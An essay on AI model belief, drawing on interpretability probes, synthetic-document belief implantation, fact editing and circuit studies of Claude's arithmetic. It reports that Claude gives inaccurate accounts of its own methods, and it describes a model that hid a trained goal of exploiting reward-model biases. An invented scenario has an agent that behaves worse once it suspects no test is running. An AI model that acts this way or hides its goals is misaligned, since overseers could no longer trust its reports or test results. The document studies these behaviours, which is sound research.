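The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score for every model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own judgment of a proposed answer, so the models recognized right answers better than they produced them.

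For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 7.2% of all questions, no correct answer appeared in the samples and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The bus question isn't one of these, because Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo", though never "Volvo Buses". Luck could explain some of these cases, since a random score would rank the right answer above four wrong ones one time in five, but above a hundred wrong ones only one time in 101.

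An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be one the model can give. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in that many samples, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. Even so, answers this rare are of little use to someone who asks once. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

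### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most apparent hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one in 96% of pairs.

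Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the model's output score for "no" from its score for "yes". This difference was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs, so most of what the probe detected had reached the output. But the model says "yes" whenever the difference is above zero, and it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions. When they moved the cutoff from 0 to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores nearly disappeared.

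This kind of bias may explain some earlier gaps between probes and answers. On Liu and colleagues' factual claims, for instance, GPT-J was right only 50.4% of the time when it had to choose between "true" and "false". But a bias toward "yes" can't explain the gap in $K$, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Three explanations for the Volvo answer

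Gemma most often wrote "BMW", but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Gemma may believe that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and fail to say so. The probe may have learned the answer, or a shortcut to it, from its own training. Or Gemma's activations may contain the information without Gemma using it. Each explanation predicts a different result in tests that go beyond ranking answers.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result |
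|---|---|---|
| Gemma believes the answer and fails to express it | Set other tasks that depend on the maker, such as telling a mechanic where to order parts | Gemma relies on Volvo Buses in most of them |
| The probe learned the answer or a shortcut | Make Gemma unlearn the fact, then run the same probe again | The probe still ranks Volvo Buses first |
| The information is present but unused | Edit the state that the probe reads | Gemma's answers and advice stay the same |

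Gekhman and colleagues removed any question that appeared in the test from the probe's training data, so the probe is unlikely to have memorized the answer. They also trained it mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. This partly answers Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's worry that probes trained on factual labels learn the labelers' distinctions instead of the model's own.

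The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. A rule that ranks names higher when they share a word with the question would order all eight pairs correctly in the Volvo case, without any knowledge of buses. It might help with spouses too, because many couples share a surname. A classifier trained only on the text can test for this, and in some studies such a classifier does as well as a probe. When models wrote out conclusions to logic problems, Villuri and colleagues could predict which were correct from ten simple features, such as length, at least as well as from activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a correct answer from four samples for 34 of 39 questions, and a method that used only surface features did so for 35. Most of those sets of four included an answer with no readable conclusion, which was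 easy to avoid. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which contain fewer surface clues, so this criticism probably applies less strongly to it.

Another check is to train the probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on other models' activations did about as well as probes trained on the model's own, largely because the models got mostly the same questions right. On factual questions where two models differed, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics. So only a little of what a probe reads about facts is specific to the model. For the bus question, a successful probe on Llama would be hard to interpret, because Llama might also have learned who makes the B58.

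Unlearning is a cleaner test because it changes the model but not the wording of the question or the candidate answers, so a shortcut based on wording would still work afterward. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and look for signs of recognition. Dingeto's method uses a model's activations to identify which candidate answer it recognizes. The method was 70 to 87% accurate in eight models, and 28 to 40% accurate on questions they had never learned to answer, where guessing would give 25%. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer, but after unlearning it fell to the level found for unknown questions.

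To find out whether the information is used, researchers have to intervene. They could shift Gemma's activation for "Volvo Buses" along the probe's direction and, separately, equally far in a random direction, then compare how each shift affects the model's answers. Li and colleagues showed that edits like this can change what a model writes in response to questions about misconceptions, but a direction that affects those answers may not affect answers about bus manufacturers.

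Behavioral evidence also suggests that models fail to express answers they have. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often find it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue, the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. When the right answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors.

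The cue also gives away information, since someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that was about as probable and began an answer of the same type. In the four models they tested this way, either cue usually changed the answer, but the models continued the correct token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So models encode some answers they don't give, but fewer than the cue's success rate suggests.

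### Whether other prompts can settle it

A behavioral interpretationist should not conclude much from Gemma's 1,000 samples, because they all came from one prompt. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's answers can depend on the prompt. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They count a fact as encoded if a model usually gets it right when given the text that preceded the fact in the original article. They say the model knows the fact only if it usually answers four separate questions about it correctly, including reversed ones such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

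GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems visible only in a model's internals.

Two other studies fit this suggestion. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning lets models recall facts they effectively cannot recall without it, even when the question needs no logical steps. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers makes it give those answers reliably, without teaching it new facts.

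An interpretationist can probably explain many of these cases by counting what a model would say under other prompts as part of its behavior. The definition in *Inside-Out* compares the internal score with every possible external score, but the experiments tested only three, so they don't show that the model encoded any fact that no behavior could reveal.

She can't count every prompt equally, though. Gemma would also name Volvo Buses if the prompt mentioned that Volvo Buses makes the B58, and this wouldn't show that it believed so beforehand. She needs prompts that don't supply the answer, or a comparison with equally suggestive prompts for a wrong answer, like the one Sok and colleagues made. She also has to decide how many prompts must elicit the answer. Calderon and colleagues require one success for encoding and four for knowledge. Smolin and Wilder's method avoids a fixed number by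 testing whether a single degree of belief predicts the answers to many prompts. On the evidence in the table, such a degree of belief would be hard to find for Gemma. It gives a probability of 0.98 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" being correct, so its behavior so far supports no clear belief about who makes the bus.

On Lewis's later view, whether Gemma believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58 depends on what the state the probe detects does in models like Gemma. If it usually leads them to assert an answer and rely on it, Gemma has that belief, and its answer of "BMW" is an exception. If it rarely affects what they write, the high ranking is no evidence of belief.

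A representationalist should not credit Gemma with the belief yet either, because nobody has shown that Gemma uses the state. The probe's scores are also a problem, since even the highest, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465. If the scores were credences, Gemma would think each candidate more likely wrong than right. A perfect $K$ requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones, and someone can rank a horse first in a race without believing that it will win.

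A fragmentation theorist can say that the information is available for one task and not for another, as with the word "dreamt". Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions fit this description well. Most models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse when they could choose it from several options. Positing a second believer adds nothing here, since no user or character is involved.

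The views would disagree more sharply about a model that used the right answer in its internal inferences if that answer never affected anything it wrote, under any prompt. A representationalist could say that this model had the belief, and a behavioral interpretationist would have to deny it. Qwen3-0.6B is close to this case, since its verdicts on the conclusions never appeared in its answers to the original prompt. But they did appear when it was given four worked examples, so both camps can say that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

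## Implanted beliefs, and beliefs a model acts on without stating

The bus question was hard to judge partly because nobody knew what Gemma had learned about the B58. Researchers can reduce that problem by training a falsehood into a model. They then know which claim to look for and can compare the model with a copy that wasn't trained on it.

### Changing the law of gravity

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 falsehoods, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as it does under Newton's law.

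Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, imitates the way a model first learns facts. The researchers start with a description of a world in which Newton published the inverse-cube law in 1687. Another language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers train Llama to predict the text of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages makes Llama less likely to bring up the false law in unrelated conversations.

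A false law of gravity has consequences far beyond the formula. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$, the time $T$ that one orbit takes would change as follows:

$$T \propto r^{3/2} \ \text{(inverse square)}, \qquad T \propto r^{2} \ \text{(inverse cube)}$$

If Earth still took one year, a planet four times as far from the Sun would take 8 years under the real law and 16 under the false inverse-cube law. Under the false law, a small disturbance would also send a planet spiraling inward or drifting away, so planets around other stars should be rarer. Memorizing the formula alone should not change a model's answers about these consequences.

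The table gives the test results for the gravity claim. Where it mentions blatant falsehoods, the result is for the whole group of nine facts that includes the gravity claim.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Solve physics problems | It uses the inverse-cube law |
| Distant consequences | Estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars | The false law affects the estimate |
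| Practical tasks | Write code or do another job to which the fact is relevant | Blatant falsehoods affect the work less than other implanted facts |
| Comparison | Read descriptions of the true and false worlds and choose the likelier one | Models often reject blatant falsehoods |
| Critique | Find the error in a text that states the law | It identifies the law as false |
| Debate | Defend the claim against another model for four turns | Models give up some blatant falsehoods |
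| Truth probe | None, since the probe reads activations | Blatant falsehoods are the least likely to register as true |

The main conflict here is between two kinds of behavior. The model calculates with the inverse-cube law but points out that the law is false when asked to criticize a text. Perhaps it only supposes that the law is true, an attitude that Chalmers distinguishes from belief. Or its beliefs may be fragmented, so that it uses the false law in calculations and the true one in criticism. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask the model to plan a real spacecraft's route. A model that only supposes the false law should drop it when a crew depends on the answer, whereas a model with fragmented beliefs should still calculate with it.

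Until someone runs such a test, none of the views supports a plain "yes". A behavioral interpreter can predict when the model will use each law, but can't assign it one law that fits everything it does. Lewis's interpreter could find that no assignment of beliefs satisfies the principles well enough to settle the matter. For a representationalist, the false law partly meets the use standard because it influences the model's work, but it fails on coherence because it conflicts with the model's own verdict on it. Schwitzgebel's description of the model as somewhere between believing and not believing seems the most accurate.

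### More plausible falsehoods

Training implanted less outrageous claims much more successfully. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked for its real opinion, it still reported that the amendment had passed. It defended this result throughout a debate. Asked to find the false belief in its own earlier answer, it raised a minor objection about a six-week abortion ban but left the result unchanged.

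Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, after similar training, considered both 350°F and 450°F for baking a cake and settled on 450°F, the implanted temperature. Across the facts tested this way, models switched answers partway through their reasoning at most about 10% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of probe. They trained the ordinary kind on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth. They counted the implant as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

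For the second kind, which they call adversarial, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

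| Method and type of falsehood | Model uses it in related tasks | Model keeps it when challenged | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Mostly | Often not | Mostly true | False |
| Documents about recent events | Yes | Yes | True | Mostly true |
| Documents with subtle technical falsehoods | Yes | Mostly | True | False |
| Documents with blatant falsehoods | Less often | Less often | Less often true | False |

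The first row gives a reason to distrust an ordinary truth probe. The probe gives much the same reading for a model that has only read a persuasive prompt as for one trained on thousands of documents. But under pressure in a debate, the prompted model often abandons the claim when the trained model does not. A researcher who let the probe overrule this behavior would conclude that the prompted model holds a belief it probably doesn't have. The result also fits with experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, which raised the suspicion that such probes partly track what a conversation takes for granted.

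For the claims in the third row, behavior and the ordinary probe are both evidence of belief, but the adversarial probe detects a difference. One of these claims is that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model uses this claim and usually defends it, so a behavioral interpretationist should say that the model believes it. Lewis should agree if the underlying state does what the model's other belief states do.

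For a representationalist, the adversarial probe matters only if the difference it detects works as doubt. Slocum and colleagues broke one such probe down into sparse autoencoder features. Some responded to false claims and to hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to things being normal or expected. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, which may be what the probe was detecting. But many people are surprised to learn that an octopus has three hearts and still believe it. A researcher could test for doubt by removing the difference from the model's activations. If the model doesn't then defend the concrete claim more firmly, the difference wasn't doubt.

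Other apparent signs of disbelief also need a comparison. When Slocum and colleagues asked models trained only on the documents what false information they had recently learned, some named the implanted fact. But models named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had learned. The subject was prominent in their activations, whether or not they represented the claim as false.

Models also often gave up an implanted fact when a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original Llama gave up true facts about as readily when the search returned a detailed falsehood. If belief requires the ability to respond to strong evidence, as Helton argues, then giving up the implanted fact is no reason to deny that the trained model believed it.

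### Belief or a well-learned role

A model might do all of this while only pretending to believe the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked models questions where the false answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend the falsehood was true often dropped it. The model trained on documents kept it much more often, at least for subtle falsehoods and for events from before the end of its original training data.

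Slocum and colleagues also tested training text that was openly labeled as false. In one version, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Llama recognized such documents as false when asked, yet the notice did little to weaken the implanted beliefs, except the blatantly false ones. In another version, the training conversations included a statement that the facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. After this training, the model stopped giving the false answers when the instruction was removed. They suggest that the model
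 learned to play a role and that its ordinary beliefs did not change.

These comparisons make role-play a worse explanation for the plausible facts, though they don't exclude it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether an implant worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief of a model. Researchers therefore can't calibrate a probe on an implanted false fact without first checking that the model believes it. The Kansas claim is a good candidate because it passed a wide range of behavioral tests, while the gravity claim is a poor one, even though the researchers trained both into the model in the same way.

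A successful implant can also disturb other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to track the effects of such training in two small models. In the model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. In the model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related ones didn't always update.

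### Editing one fact at a time

An older approach changes a fact by altering a small part of the network directly. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT, an influential method of this kind that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. AlphaEdit treats one of the network's matrices as a lookup system. The key is the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the best temperature for baking cakes", and the value is what the matrix returns for that key. AlphaEdit changes the matrix so that the same key returns "450°F".

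In a simplified version, let $W$ be the matrix, $k$ the key and $v^*$ the new value. The edit and its effect on some other activation $q$ are

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}, \qquad W'q = Wq + \frac{k^{\top}q}{k^{\top}k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

If $q$ is the same as $k$, the fraction $k^{\top}q / k^{\top}k$ is 1 and the matrix returns the new value. As an invented example, suppose $k$ is (3, 4). A paraphrase with the activation (4, 3) gets $24/25$, or 96%, of the change. A question about how quickly bakery ovens wear out, with the activation (4, −3), gets none. AlphaEdit is designed to protect unrelated facts by confining its changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. This may also prevent an edit from affecting consequences that the model computes in other ways.

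In Slocum and colleagues' tests, edited models often picked up one aspect of a fact but failed to connect it with the rest. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should study neuroscience, the model trained on documents recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model listed general considerations on both sides and didn't mention the claim. Making more edits per fact didn't consistently improve the results.

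The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing, because the method suits short associations such as "the capital of France is Rome", and the researchers had to break long stories into such pieces. Still, if a model repeats an edited sentence but is otherwise unchanged, behavioral interpretationists and representationalists can agree that it hasn't acquired much of a belief.

### Beliefs from a prompt

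Training a separate model for every falsehood is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model that believes any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of different facts, with each document's fact in the prompt, and tested it on facts that weren't in the training documents.

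The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on facts without citing the prompt, even in its written reasoning. This raised the belief rate further on some tests but made it harder to trust, because the training rewarded the same behavior that the researchers were counting as belief.

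For independent evidence they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an activation in the middle of the network points toward:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and the matrix $J_l$ estimates how that activation affects the final layer. The model's last steps, a rescaling and the matrix $U$, turn the result into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in these scores while a model processed text that took the false fact for granted. The words appeared often in the original model, but in the newly trained model they appeared about as rarely as when a model states something true.

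The lens and the belief rate agree, but the model's later behavior only partly supports them. When a user challenged its answer twice, the model gave up facts from the prompt more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact gave up theirs. The lens readings had not shown this difference. Perhaps the lens measures whether the model has active doubts while it writes, and the doubts arise only after a challenge. Or the doubts may already have been there in a form the lens missed, since the researchers had fitted the lens to the model before training.

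A behavioral interpretationist can accept the lens as a clue and still give more weight to the conversations. A representationalist should be cautious too, because finding no sign of disbelief doesn't show that the model believes the fact. If the model reliably acts on the fact until someone objects, it may believe it briefly in that conversation, or it may only be going along with the prompt.

### How Claude adds, and how it explains adding

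Implanted facts are about the outside world. When a model's output instead describes the model's own workings, researchers can check that description by looking inside the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. It uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that computes the last digit exactly, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The network then combines the results. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer would have to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

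Work on other models suggests how a network could find a last digit without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and proposed that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives

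$$216^\circ + 324^\circ = 540^\circ = 360^\circ + 180^\circ$$

After one full turn, the hand points to 180°, which is the position of 5.

When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally.

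The circuit evidence comes from a replacement model that, as *Circuit Tracing* explains, approximates the original and is easier to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only part of the computation, so Claude might also do something like carrying that the researchers missed. Even then, Claude's explanation would leave out the two paths they found.

The circuit shows that Claude's explanation of what it did is probably false, but not that Claude believes something else. Similarly, a brain scan could show that someone is wrong about how they recognize faces without showing that they are insincere. The Opera House probe, by contrast, seemed to show that the chatbot registered a date as wrong while endorsing it, but nobody has found a state in Claude that represents the two-path method and contradicts its explanation.

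Claude may therefore have a false belief about itself, or it may have no belief about its own method and just be explaining how to add. To help decide between these, a researcher could ask Claude which sums it is most likely to get wrong. If it believes that it carries digits, it should expect more mistakes in sums with many carries and be more inclined to check them. She could also ask it how a pocket calculator got 95. If Claude again describes carrying the 1, it is probably giving a standard explanation of addition, regardless of what did the adding.

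On the behavioral view, the answers to such questions determine what Claude believes. Under Lewis's principle of charity, Claude could quite possibly have a false belief, because almost everything it has read about mental addition describes how people do it. Claude would then be like the person with the misprinted almanac, wrong for understandable reasons. A representationalist would want to find a state that represents Claude's own method and affects more than this one explanation. Someone who treats the assistant as a character could say that the character adds the way people do, but this would not make the explanation true of the network. A habit of repeating human explanations is enough to explain the reply, so the evidence so far doesn't establish that Claude has any belief about its method.

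Claude's accounts of its own work are sometimes right. When it wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. This is weaker evidence of a false account than the addition circuit, because their method could have missed the calculation. The evidence was better when they gave Claude a hint about the answer, because it sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

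### Acting on a state without mentioning it

In the addition case, Claude gives an account of itself that may not affect anything else it does. Conversely, a state can guide what a model does without appearing in its words.

Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, saying it has too little information. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known people and things suppresses that default and Claude answers. Claude normally declines to answer questions about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

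This can also happen without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the feature may become active anyway, and Claude makes something up. The active feature then has some of the effects of a false belief that Claude knows the answer, since it determines whether Claude answers or declines. A representationalist would also want to know whether it affects other decisions, such as whether to look the person up, because a state that only releases an answer is more like a switch than a belief.

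Similarly, a model might behave well during an evaluation because it recognizes that it is being tested, and behave worse afterward. Sutradhar and Roger point out that such a model would be acting on an accurate belief about its situation, which makes the problem hard to catch. The model could do this without mentioning the test in its reply or its written reasoning.

Suppose an AI agent handles complaints for an online shop and could finish sooner by closing difficult ones without reading them. The shop is a simulation. The agent never mentions this, but a probe indicates that it has noticed. Researchers weaken the state that the probe reads and run the same cases again. They also test an equally large edit in a random direction and, separately, a prompt rewritten to remove the signs of a test. The figures are invented.

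| Version | Complaints closed unread |
|---|---|
| Original agent, original prompt | 2% |
| State for "this is a test" weakened | 14% |
| Random edit of the same size | 4% |
| Original agent, signs of a test removed | 13% |

The random edit raises the rate by 2 percentage points, so general disruption probably explains only a small part of the 12-point rise after the targeted edit. The researchers still have to check that the targeted edit hasn't weakened caution in general, which they could do by applying it to work in which the agent has no reason to suspect a test. If the agent becomes just as careless there, "this is a test" is the wrong description of the state.

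An interpretationist can count the change in conduct as behavioral evidence, because behavioral evidence includes what a system would do in other circumstances. Although the researchers edited the network's internals, they observed outward behavior, the agent closing complaints. An interpretationist can answer the objection that an edited network is a different system by pointing to the last row of the table, where the original agent behaves in almost the same way when the signs of a test are gone. The edit therefore reproduces an ordinary change in the agent's situation and shows how the original agent is disposed to act.

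If no change to the prompt had that effect, a strict behavioral interpretationist could set the edited runs aside as facts about a different system. Lewis could still use them if they showed what the state generally does in agents of this kind. A representationalist could use them as evidence that the state influences the agent's decisions.

The views would mostly agree about results like those in the table. The agent treats the shop differently when it sees signs of a test, the state that registers those signs causes the difference, and the agent has said nothing to the contrary, so it is reasonable to say that it believes it is being tested. Assuming a second believer or a second fragment would explain nothing more.

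Researchers could also implant the opposite belief, that no test is taking place. Sutradhar and Roger made a preliminary attempt to use their method this way in safety tests, with scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. It didn't help, because the small model they studied often already acted as if it believed such scenarios. An implant can't reveal the effect of a suspicion the model doesn't have, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a model that recognizes tests more often.

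The views differ again if the agent denies that it has noticed a test. Anthropic describes a comparable case in which its researchers trained a version of Claude to have the goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score its answers during training. Claude was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features inside it for appeasing those biases. If an agent's denial were like this, its conduct and its internal state would both be evidence against what it said, and even a behavioral interpretationist could conclude that the denial was false. She would be relying on how the agent acts when signs of a test are present and when they are absent, which the internal finding would have led her to examine.
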